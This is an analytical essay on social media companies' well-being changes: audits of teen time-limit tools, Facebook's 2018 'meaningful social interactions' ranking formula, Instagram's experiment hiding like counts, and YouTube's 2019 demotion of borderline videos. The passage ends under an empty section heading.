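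The count of five in seven is less precise than it looks. One of the seven tools was a setting for hiding likes, which has little to do with time limits. Another was an option to reset recommendations, but the testers say they tested only the related "not interested" button. The other five were aimed more directly at time or interruptions, and two of them worked. The grading was also somewhat loose, since the dashboard was graded green even though users have to activate it themselves and the rubric reserves green for tools that are on by default.

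The testers' failure to find Take a Break is particularly odd because Mosseri testified that Meta had made it the default on all teen accounts in late 2024. The testimony and the test result could both be correct if Meta had merged the old session reminder into the new 60-minute notification, which the testers did find. In that case, the tool that Volichenko's team wanted to switch on had become a different one with a single daily threshold.

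Meta said the audit misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, TribLive reports. Fairplay and its partners were hardly neutral. They were campaigning for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require social media companies to design their products with children's safety in mind, and they used the results to argue for it. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the passages about legislation. The testers published their scenarios and recorded their screens, so Meta could have responded to the findings on each tool.

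A second audit, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* (2026), tested 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Laura Edelson of Northeastern University and her colleagues checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Only 35 passed both tests. Nine were missing, 34 were broken and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. One in three of the tools to curb compulsive use passed.

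The companies disputed these results as well. Duffy reports failure rates from 50% on TikTok to 73% on Snapchat in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. TikTok replied that an internal review had found its features working as intended. Snapchat objected that many tests involved deliberate attempts to get round protections, which typical users don't make. The testers found that a child on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok could snooze the prompt to take a break and go back to the feed. Meta and YouTube said the feature was meant to work this way, and that children could not dismiss limits set by their parents. The audit did not test parental controls, which include the firmest limits on offer.

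An audit like this can explain a result when usage figures don't. If a company reports that a reminder had no effect on average viewing time, perhaps nobody found the setting, the reminder failed to appear, or everyone dismissed it. Each problem would need a different fix, and a tester with a phone can often tell which one it is. Outsiders can also run the test without the company's permission and repeat it after the next update, so they might notice if a tool has been removed.

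But an audit cannot measure how many people use a tool or how much time it saves them. TikTok's prompt could appear every day as advertised and still cut viewing by only 1.4%. The teenagers in an audit are also invented, and the researchers posing as them know what to look for. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) partly fills this gap by timing real participants as they look for settings. One found YouTube's break reminder without help, but it took three and a half minutes. That is quick enough for someone who has decided to look, but probably too slow for a teenager who is halfway through a video and has never heard of the reminder.

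### The case for safer defaults

Mosseri told the court that there were "no silver bullets" and that Meta had to do many things that add up. This is the most sensible defence of the optional tools. They help some people, they have no downside for users, and Meta has no obvious duty to interrupt everyone else. But it would take about seven tools as effective as TikTok's prompt to lower use by 10%, assuming each worked as well alongside the others as it did alone.

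Changes to default settings have a better record. Edelson and her colleagues praised Instagram for making teenagers' accounts private by default, and TikTok for giving children under 13 a version in which they can watch but not comment or send messages. Children get both protections without having to find a setting. Meta says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the Teen Account restrictions on. These users need a parent's permission to remove the restrictions, so the figure is weak evidence that they like them, but it does show that the defaults stay in place.

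YouTube took five years to make its optional reminder a default for American teenagers, and Instagram took almost three to do the same with Take a Break. The insiders on Volichenko's team had asked for that change without success. Meta made the change after dozens of states sued in 2023, and it announced Teen Accounts shortly before the House of Representatives took up the Kids Online Safety Act. Outside pressure is therefore the more likely cause, although the dates alone cannot prove it.

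Private accounts protect teenagers from strangers but don't directly limit how long they scroll. Meta's main evidence that the new accounts reduce time on the app is its statement that teenagers who have them spend less time on Instagram at night. That is plausible, because sleep mode mutes notifications automatically, but Meta gave no figures. The 60-minute notification looks weaker because a 15-year-old, who needs a parent's approval to change the setting, can still snooze the reminder for the rest of the day, every day. Meta's 2026 settlement with the states calls for prompts every 15 minutes by default, which gives a teenager more chances to stop.

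Defaults for teenagers also miss those whose Instagram accounts list an adult age. A child who joins at ten by claiming to be 13 will be listed as 18 at age 15. Meta said in 2025 that it had begun using AI to look for teenagers registered as adults.

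## Facebook's 2018 News Feed change

The News Feed is the list of posts that people scroll through when they open Facebook. The company changed it seven months before giving people a dashboard of their own use. On 4 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promised to work on "making sure that time spent on Facebook is time well spent", as DW reported in *Zuckerberg makes 'fixing' Facebook a personal goal* (2018). A week later he announced that the feed would show more from friends and family and less from businesses and publishers, whose posts were "crowding out the personal moments", in a phrase quoted in TechCentral's *Facebook unveils sweeping changes* (2018). Advertisements were exempt, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018).

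Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with others, and he warned that time on Facebook would probably fall. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, told CNN that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend" and undervaluing meaningful interactions. Mosseri seemed to agree with Harris, who had asked companies to stop judging their products by how much time people spent on them.

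At the end of the month, Facebook (2018) announced that it had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was a fall of about 5%, WGBH (2018) reported, or just over two minutes a day for each of 1.4 billion daily users. The new ranking can't have caused the fall, because it came in the last quarter of 2017. Zuckerberg credited changes made that autumn, such as showing fewer viral videos. Computerworld New Zealand noted that the News Feed change might reduce use further.

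The figure is Facebook's own, and outsiders can't check it. But it is more than three times the 1.4% fall that TikTok measured after introducing its prompt, and Zuckerberg reported it to investors as an achievement. This seems to conflict with Harris's view that competition stops companies from giving up users' attention. The internal documents help explain why Facebook was willing to give some up.

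### How the score worked

Facebook uses engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by how likely each item is to make the user react or keep watching. Meta says the system gathers the posts a person could see from friends, groups and Pages (public profiles run by businesses and organisations), then uses thousands of signals to predict how the person will respond to each post. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that the system combines these predictions into a single score for each post, recalculates the scores whenever the person refreshes the feed, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

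Mosseri announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would favour posts likely to start "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". Inside the company, "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, became a points system. Teams measured their success in these points and arranged the feed to maximise them. The details are public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents.

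Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* lists the points Facebook assigned to each type of interaction for the first half of 2018. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text, earned five, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment counted as significant if it had at least five or so different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

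Staff worked out these values in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful, and learned that people cared more about who responded than about how. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting such feedback. The points therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what would keep them posting. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out that the company didn't appear to have asked people about the content of the posts and comments.

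Two hypothetical posts show what the formula rewarded. One is a photo of a new puppy, and the other accuses the town's teachers of brainwashing children. Facebook expects them to get the following responses.

| Response | Points each | Puppy photo | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 likes: 100 points | 20 likes: 20 points |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 "love": 50 points | 30 "angry": 150 points |
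| Significant comment | 30 | 4 comments: 120 points | 25 comments: 750 points |
| Reshare with significant text | 30 | none | 5 reshares: 150 points |
| Total | | 270 points | 1,070 points |

The accusation gets fewer responses than the puppy photo, 80 against 114, but four times the points. The formula counted a comment's length but not its tone, so "You should be ashamed of yourself" scored as much as "I'm so happy for you both". Responses from strangers had a lower weight, but even if strangers wrote every response to the accusation, it would score 321, still more than the puppy photo would with every response from friends at full value. The example shows that a post could gain more from starting an argument than from pleasing people, but it doesn't predict what anyone would have seen, because the real system used many other signals.

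### What Facebook's researchers found

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in autumn 2018. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the Wall Street Journal describe his email in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people attacking it or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and that many other publishers had the same problem.

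In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties had noticed too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties that run negative campaigns have an obvious reason to blame the algorithm, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the click data. However, the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

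In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and in 2019 they found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The change also had some benefits. One memo recorded that users found content shared by close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances.

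A former member of one of Facebook's integrity teams, which work on the quality and trustworthiness of content, explained in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that the company's culture of internal posting makes the leaked documents easy to misread. A memo may record only one employee's opinion. In this case, though, surveys, click data and reactions all supported the same conclusion.

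### Which remedies Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In tests, weakening the boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

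Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of post. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Zuckerberg was therefore judging a fix to the MSI metric by its effect on MSI. Angry comments earned points, so a fix that discouraged them would almost inevitably fail that test.

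Facebook's staff had more freedom in places where they feared violence. An undated internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a one-month test in at-risk countries outside the United States. The test would slow posts that were spreading fast, demote deep reshares or remove the downstream boost from all content, and compare the results with a control group. Staff liked these limits because they depend on how a post spreads, so nobody has to judge what it says. Facebook's software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in those countries. According to the staff, demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

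The angry reaction took longest to fix. It was worth five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. Employees proposed cutting it further in 2019, but Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute. In 2020 the company lowered all reactions to one and a half likes, then in September set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had never been a trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active.

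They are right about this change, but it was an easy one to make. Anger was the least used reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 63 billion likes, so ignoring it was unlikely to reduce activity much. The change also left most of the incentive in place. With the new values for "angry" and "love", and comments still at 30 points, the accusation in the example would score 920 and the puppy photo 240.

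Public criticism seems to have had some influence. In July 2020 staff consulted the communications department about whether giving anger zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable", and chose zero. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. This followed user surveys and criticism of Facebook's role in the events leading up to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

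### The reason Facebook gave its staff

Zuckerberg's public posts left out a second motive. Likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. According to internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Staff never fully worked out the cause of the decline, but concluded that professionally made content, including video, was probably part of the problem. An employee in a training video gave both reasons for the change, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

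The two motives are compatible, and Facebook may have sincerely held both. But they explain why it could accept less viewing time. Facebook thought passive viewing was driving people away, so it gave up some of it to get more comments and posts, which it thought would keep them. Viewing and commenting are both forms of engagement, so the company had replaced one measure of use with another, whereas Harris had wanted a measure of whether Facebook improved people's lives.

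By Facebook's own standards, the change worked for a while. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note described by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. By early 2019, the ranking team had decided that pursuing MSI was no longer an effective way to get people to open the app more often.

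The campaign's clearest contribution was the slogan. It may also have made the well-being argument more attractive to executives, but the published accounts of the documents attribute the timing to the falling numbers. Staff adopted "meaningful interactions" as a goal in November 2017 and rushed to have the points ready by the end of the year.

Facebook disputed the Journal's account in 2021. A spokesperson told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*) that the change was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the formula rewarded hostile posts. A company spokeswoman told CNN that the points were not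 a "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that it had tested the formula three times before launch.

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, replied to the whole Journal series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021). He rejected the claim that the company ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. That must sometimes be true, and Facebook did adopt several of its researchers' ideas. But Clegg did not mention the ranking formula. In the case Stepanov recorded, the drawback that concerned Zuckerberg was a loss of engagement.

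### What outsiders could measure

Independent researchers have confirmed that the change had a large effect on feeds. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares ranking changes from 2016, 2018 and 2021, and finds that the 2018 one altered the mix of posts the most. The change was meant to bring back family news, but it also made political posts a much larger share of what people saw, immediately and lastingly. Facebook had filtered out many posts from Pages that got little response. Most of these were not political, because people tend to respond to political posts by arguing about them.

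*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) uses data on news links to study the same change. It finds lower engagement, a wider ideological gap between audiences and a larger role for low-quality sources. These findings fit the internal memos, but the effect of the new ranking is hard to isolate because American politics was also changing and there was no unaffected group of users for comparison.

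Kevin Reuning and his colleagues studied local party pages and found that engagement with many local Republican parties' pages shifted around the time of the change, and only on Facebook. Reuning said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Meta called the findings "implausible" and said other factors could explain the differences.

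This was a substantive change by the definition used for the other cases, because Facebook altered its ranking and its product goals, with a large and lasting effect on what people saw. The change also did some of the harm that Facebook's own researchers were warning about by the end of the year. Later adjustments have been just as consequential. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analyses 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations and finds that Facebook's ranking sharply reduced the visibility of news until early 2025, when the company reversed course and reactions to news jumped.

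### Turning the ranking off

Facebook's staff had turned off engagement-based ranking in experiments, and a 2018 presentation reported that use "immediately drops" wherever they did so, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee who wrote the presentation also thought that ranking had devalued friendship, because if the software hides dull posts, adding a friend has no drawback, so people add friends they barely know and share less that is personal.

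The best-known outside test took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta gave academics unusual access. For three months, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil language on Facebook. So the ranking held people's attention, as Harris would expect, but removing it had mixed effects on the quality of what they saw.

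The project's three feed experiments did not make people less polarised and had no notable effect on their political attitudes, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The project's leaders said in University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that they did not know why, and that three months might have been too short.

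The design also cannot capture how the ranking influenced what parties and publishers wrote, which was what worried Facebook's researchers about the 2018 change. Giving some users a chronological feed does not change the Polish party's incentive, because it would still be writing for everyone else. An experiment on individual users can therefore find no effect on attitudes even if the ranking has made politics nastier for everybody. The 2020 results are a better guide to what an individual user gains from opting out. Meta's 2026 settlement will let teenagers do this through a non-personalised feed.

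### How much friends' content is left

Zuckerberg had promised a feed built around friends and family, but by January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, on friends' content. These figures appear in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a November ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. Friends' original posts made up fewer than 15% of the items in Facebook's main feed. The share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter in two years. Most time on both apps now went to video, much of it Reels, which are short clips from strangers that software picks for each user.

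Meta had an incentive to present these numbers, because the less its apps depended on friends, the more they competed with TikTok and YouTube, which weakened the monopoly case. But the numbers come from Meta's internal records, and the government's lawyers had the chance to challenge them at a six-week trial.

The ranking is only part of the explanation. The court found that people now post less in public and send more private messages, so Meta has fewer friends' posts to show. It also pointed to faster phone networks, better recommendation software and lists of friends that have gone stale. In an experiment after the 2020 one, Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and lowered it by 20% in others. Time spent barely changed in either group. Facebook could apparently have kept more of its promise without losing much of users' time, as long as there were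 friends' posts to show. But staff thought that increasing the number of those posts was "almost impossible".

Competition explains much of the rest. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to stop users leaving for TikTok, even though Reels carries fewer advertisements and cost Meta revenue in the short term. Instagram users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it. Harris had described this kind of competition in his 2017 TED talk. In 2018 Facebook could give up some viewing time to encourage more conversation, but once TikTok offered an endless supply of video, Meta went back to promoting the passive viewing that Zuckerberg had called worse for people.

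The court took a more favorable view, concluding that Meta was "giving its customers what they want". Users tell Meta in surveys that they want more content from their friends, but the judge gave more weight to what they do. Relying on behavior was a reasonable way to decide which apps compete with one another. As a judgment about well-being, though, it assumes that people want whatever holds their attention, which Harris has disputed since his first slides.

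## Hiding like counts on Instagram

In April 2019 Instagram announced a test that would hide the like counts on other people's posts. Adam Mosseri, who had moved to Instagram from the News Feed, wanted to "depressurize Instagram" and make it "less of a competition", according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. The documents that Frances Haugen later disclosed include the test's results, so outsiders can compare what the change did for users with what it cost the company.

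### The case against like counts

A like count shows everyone how popular a post is. Critics said this encourages people to judge themselves against others. A teenager whose photo gets 30 likes can see that a classmate's got 300. The count also rises unpredictably, like the slot-machine rewards in Harris's 2013 slides. By 2019 Snapchat had no public counts, and the artist Ben Grosser had built browser extensions that removed them from other networks.

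Facebook's own researchers found some support for the complaint. For *Social Comparison and Facebook: Feedback, Positivity, and Opportunities for Comparison*, they surveyed 38,000 people in 18 countries. People who often compared themselves with others had seen more feedback on their friends' posts. They also spent more time on Facebook, so the feedback may not have caused the comparison.

A later internal survey of 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India included direct questions about like counts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper based on the disclosed documents, reports that 27% of the girls often or very often felt worse about themselves because of other people's like counts. But 37% felt worse about their bodies or appearance because of other people's posts, which would remain if the counts were hidden.

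Instagram also had a commercial reason to try hiding like counts. It relies on its users for content, and in earlier research, 37% of teenagers said they had abandoned a post partly because it wouldn't get enough likes or comments.

*Instagram Is Testing a Change That Could Benefit Your Mental Health* (Ortutay, 2019) described the test of hiding like counts as a response to criticism that the counts harmed mental health. The published accounts don't credit any particular campaign with the test.

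### What the test found

Staff called the test Project Daisy. Users could still see like counts on their own posts but not on anyone else's. Instagram tried this in six countries, then extended it to some users in the rest of the world in November 2019, according to CBS News' *Instagram hiding "like" counts in worldwide test*.

The main experiment ran for six weeks from 14 November and covered 12% of Instagram's monthly users. Instagram surveyed users before the change and again in the third and seventh weeks. The last survey included about 2,800 younger users with hidden counts and 2,700 with visible ones. Their average answers, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

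| Question about the past seven days | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

Hiding like counts led younger users to compare likes less often, as Instagram had intended. The drop was about the same as if one in five of them had moved one step down the answer scale. One tester looked forward to being "the only one that will notice if it flopped". But the effect was small compared with the ordinary differences between people. The researchers reported a correlation of 0.07, so hiding the counts accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in answers.

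People's feelings about the feed didn't improve. Older users felt very slightly worse in the third week, but the gap had closed by the seventh. People also found it harder to tell which posts were popular, which mattered to some. One said that a meme with a hundred thousand likes might be worth reading, but that they would scroll past one without a count.

With like counts hidden, time on the app fell by 0.29%, or about ten seconds for someone who spends an hour a day there. Among teenagers the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Likes fell by 1.2% and comments by 2.1%. The marketing firm HypeAuditor found that influencers' likes fell by 3% to 15% in many of the trial areas, according to Varsity's *Instagram*, but influencers are not typical users and other things may have changed in the same months. The number of new posts did not clearly rise, so there was no clear sign that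 people were sharing posts they would otherwise have abandoned.

Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. For every $10 billion Instagram earned, the loss could have been anywhere from $10 million to $190 million. This loss doesn't fit Harris's account of how attention becomes revenue, because users saw almost as many ads as before but clicked on them 0.9% less often. The case study doesn't give a reason, but perhaps a high like count works as a recommendation for ads as well as posts.

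Facebook also tested hiding like counts on its main app, but only in Australia and on a smaller scale, with about 20,700 users in one test and 8,300 in another. The research team recommended dropping the change on Facebook because likes were "not a top concern for people". According to the case study, however, teenagers had responded similarly on both apps. Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so adults' indifference decided the outcome.

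### How executives expected the press to react

The researchers tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram, but they admitted that their findings didn't strongly support one and called it "a judgment call". They cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" in its favour and thought it could help define Instagram's values. The company planned to launch on 3 March 2020, with a publicity strategy meant to ensure that Facebook as a whole got the credit.

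According to *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), staff showed Mark Zuckerberg a slide about the results in 2020 that read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". While discussing how to present the findings to him, executives wrote that the press and parents would take a launch as "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users". They thought a launch would work especially well alongside other announcements that the press would like.

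This is unusually direct evidence that executives valued a well-being feature for its effect on the company's image. But image does not seem to have been their only concern, since they could have launched in March 2020 and been praised for it. Instead the launch slipped by 14 months, and a follow-up document discussed blocking it because the change had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue.

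### From default to option

In April 2021 Instagram began testing an option for users to hide like counts. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had been working with outside experts, including the National Eating Disorders Association. Instagram and Facebook made the option available to everyone that May. Facebook (2021) said people had found hidden counts "beneficial for some and annoying to others", particularly those who used the counts to see what was popular.

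Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had been "pretty polarizing" and had changed how people felt and how much they used Instagram less than the company expected. The survey and usage figures support what he said about feelings and use. In his reported remarks, he did not mention the fall in revenue. The optional version avoided most of that loss, since it had no big effect on how much people used the app, according to Bloomberg News' *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying*.

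Making the setting optional removed most of its benefit. According to an internal document from August 2021, quoted by state lawyers who later sued Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Staff had warned beforehand that an optional setting was "highly unlikely to be useful". By the definition used for the other cases, the optional setting was a cosmetic change.

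But the other 65% of people turned the counts back on. They had to change a setting to do so, which is decent evidence that many of them missed the counts. Such a high rate suggests that the test version made the setting easy to find. Neither figure reliably measures what people wanted, and the excerpt the lawyers quoted doesn't explain how Meta ran the comparison.

Critics have used the documents to make two opposite criticisms of Meta. Wells and her colleagues wrote that hiding likes didn't improve life for teenagers and that Facebook offered it anyway to look good. The state lawyers argued that hiding likes did improve teenagers' well-being and that Meta refused to make it the default because of the cost. The lawyers cite researchers who recommended a launch in October 2020 and called the change one of the clearest things Instagram could do about social comparison.

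Most of the disagreement is about what counts as well-being. Hiding likes didn't change people's general mood, but a spring 2020 survey that 15,000 people answered twice found that it reduced negative social comparison by 2%. One of Meta's researchers regarded that reduction as a form of well-being in itself. That is defensible, but a parent who hears that a feature improves well-being probably expects their child to feel better.

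### Tests by outsiders

In *Why Instagram’s Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, Grosser argued that the test was too weak to detect much effect. Users could still see their own likes, and all other counts stayed visible, so people could judge a post by its comment count instead. He wrote that a company would design this kind of test if it hoped to conclude that hiding likes makes little difference. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't prove that Instagram wanted the test to fail. Nobody has run a stronger version on a comparable scale.

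The independent experiments are much smaller, and none of them measures how people feel after months without like counts. In *Hiding Instagram Likes*, 280 American users imagined getting more or fewer likes than they wanted, with the count either visible to others or hidden. Imagining more likes than they wanted made them less lonely but increased their negative feelings, and this result was stronger when others could see the count. When the likes were low, it made no difference whether others could see them. This weakens the case for hiding likes, because Instagram hoped to spare people the embarrassment of publicly getting too few. But imagining a low count is a poor test of how people feel when their classmates can see a real one.

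A 2025 experiment supports the critics' claim about comparison. Bowen Xiao and colleagues had 981 Canadian undergraduates take part in a social media simulation. Those who received fewer likes than their peers reported lower self-esteem and fewer positive emotions, and shy students reacted more strongly, according to Simply Psychology's *Fewer Likes on Social Media Linked to Lower Self-Esteem in Young Adults*. The students could see that they had fewer likes than others, so hiding other people's totals might have reduced the effect. The experiment didn't test that, and the drop in self-esteem may not last.

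X, formerly Twitter, made a related change when it stopped showing who had liked a post but kept the count. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examined 154,122 posts and found no detectable rise in likes for posts that people might be embarrassed to endorse. In an accompanying survey of 203 people, participants said they would be slightly more willing to like such posts if their likes were private. As on Instagram, the change affected behaviour less than people might have guessed.

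Outside researchers have had to study hidden likes without Instagram's internal data. In *Factors Affecting Short-Form Video Enjoyment*, Vaswani and Carolan (2025) noted that earlier research had not established whether visible likes cause people to watch for longer. They tested this using Instagram's setting for hiding like counts. Six years earlier, Instagram had measured how hiding likes affected time in the app, with 12% of its users.

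### Declining a small benefit, or advertising it

Even without advertising revenue, Instagram would have had good reasons to leave like counts visible. Hiding them hadn't improved people's mood and had made popular posts harder to find, and most users given hidden counts switched them back on. Keeping the counts for these reasons wouldn't necessarily mean putting profit first. In 2019 Mosseri promised to make "decisions that hurt the business if they help people's well-being and health", as Varsity quoted him. Since hiding the counts helped people so little, he could keep them and reasonably say that he hadn't broken his promise.

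Instagram earned money from advertising, and its staff considered the revenue it would lose by hiding like counts. When a change has a small benefit and causes a measurable loss of revenue, sincere doubt about the benefit and a wish to protect revenue lead to the same decision. Even with the documents, outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive.

There were also arguments for going ahead. Small average effects can add up on an app this large. Wells and colleagues report that about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day. If all of them responded like the younger users in the survey, the total effect would equal 4.4 million teenagers comparing likes one step less often. The benefit may also have been larger than average for the girls who said that like counts often made them feel worse.

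Instagram also tested a compromise that hid the counts on ordinary users' posts but kept them for accounts with many followers, so that people could still see what was popular without comparing themselves with their friends. This also reduced negative comparison, but by less than hiding all the counts. Another disclosed document, described by The Wire, suggested capping the reaction counts people see on others' posts.

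A company that wants a better image has a reason to make the smallest change that reporters will still cover, because most of the benefit to its image comes from the announcement. Such a change can still help users, depending on the setting they get. Hiding like counts by default would have helped a little, whatever the motive. Instagram's smaller change drew some criticism, and Platformer called it "a remarkable anticlimax".

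Campaigners can also use their influence on the wrong feature. The like count was easy to explain and photograph, and experts and journalists welcomed the idea of hiding it. The Harvard case study counts 70 recommendations in the disclosed research, including built-in breaks in scrolling, which are much closer to what Harris had asked for. It concludes that Facebook chose a relatively small change that let it appear to address the harm while protecting its commercial goals.

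Hiding the counts only for teenagers was probably the best compromise. Younger users cut back more on comparing likes, and their time on the app did not clearly drop. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states now requires hidden counts as the default for teenagers. The 2019 test suggests that teenagers will compare likes a little less often, but that most won't feel much different.

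## YouTube's 2019 change to its recommendations

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer conspiracy videos. No law required this, and viewers did not have to change a setting for it to take effect, as they did with the break reminders YouTube had introduced the year before. A former YouTube engineer had spent more than two years documenting the problem. Of the voluntary changes to ranking since 2013, this one probably has the best claim to be an insider's success.

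### A record of what YouTube recommended

Guillaume Chaslot worked on recommendations at YouTube in 2011 and then for Google until 2013. He says Google fired him for trying to give users more control over the algorithms. Neither company addressed this claim when MIT Technology Review (2018) asked about it.

YouTube shows how many times people have watched a video but not how many times it has recommended the video. Chaslot wanted to know whether a conspiracy video with 2.5 million views had spread by itself or whether YouTube had suggested it 50 million times. In 2016 he began to collect data with software that repeatedly opened a video and followed the "Up next" suggestion. He published the results on a website called AlgoTransparency. Searches such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming" led towards conspiracy theories. For "is the earth flat or round", the most common words in the recommended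 videos included "proof" and "secret".

Chaslot picked the search terms himself, so his results couldn't show how often ordinary viewers ended up watching such videos. But they gave journalists findings they could report. The Guardian published a story based on his data on 2 February 2018, and Google announced information labels for some videos the same day, according to AlgoTransparency's *Our impact*. Chaslot then contributed to The Wall Street Journal's *How YouTube Drives People to the Internet's Darkest Corners*, which found that YouTube often recommended divisive, misleading or false videos. In March the researcher Zeynep Tufekci reached a similar conclusion in the New York Times, based on an experiment that *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism* (Morris, 2018) called unscientific.

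YouTube replied that its system had "changed substantially" since Chaslot's time and now considered how satisfied viewers were as well as how long they watched.

### Demotion without removal

The new policy covered "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules, and videos that could "misinform users in harmful ways". YouTube's examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatant falsehoods about events like the 9/11 attacks. The company said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site, beginning with a very small set in the United States. The videos stayed up, people could still find them by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

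The system depends on human raters, who follow public guidelines. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* says that up to nine of them assess each video and that doctors advise on medical claims. Raters consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube combines their answers into a score and trains software to predict the same judgments for unrated videos. If the software classifies a video as borderline, the recommendation system demotes it.

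The 2019 change was a real departure from engagement-based ranking, because clicks and watch time count for less if a video is borderline. YouTube later wrote that it doesn't want to recommend flat-earth videos, even though people may be "very satisfied" by them.

Tubefilter reported that Chaslot called the announcement "a great victory which will save thousands" and "only the beginning of a more humane technology".

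### What the 70% measured

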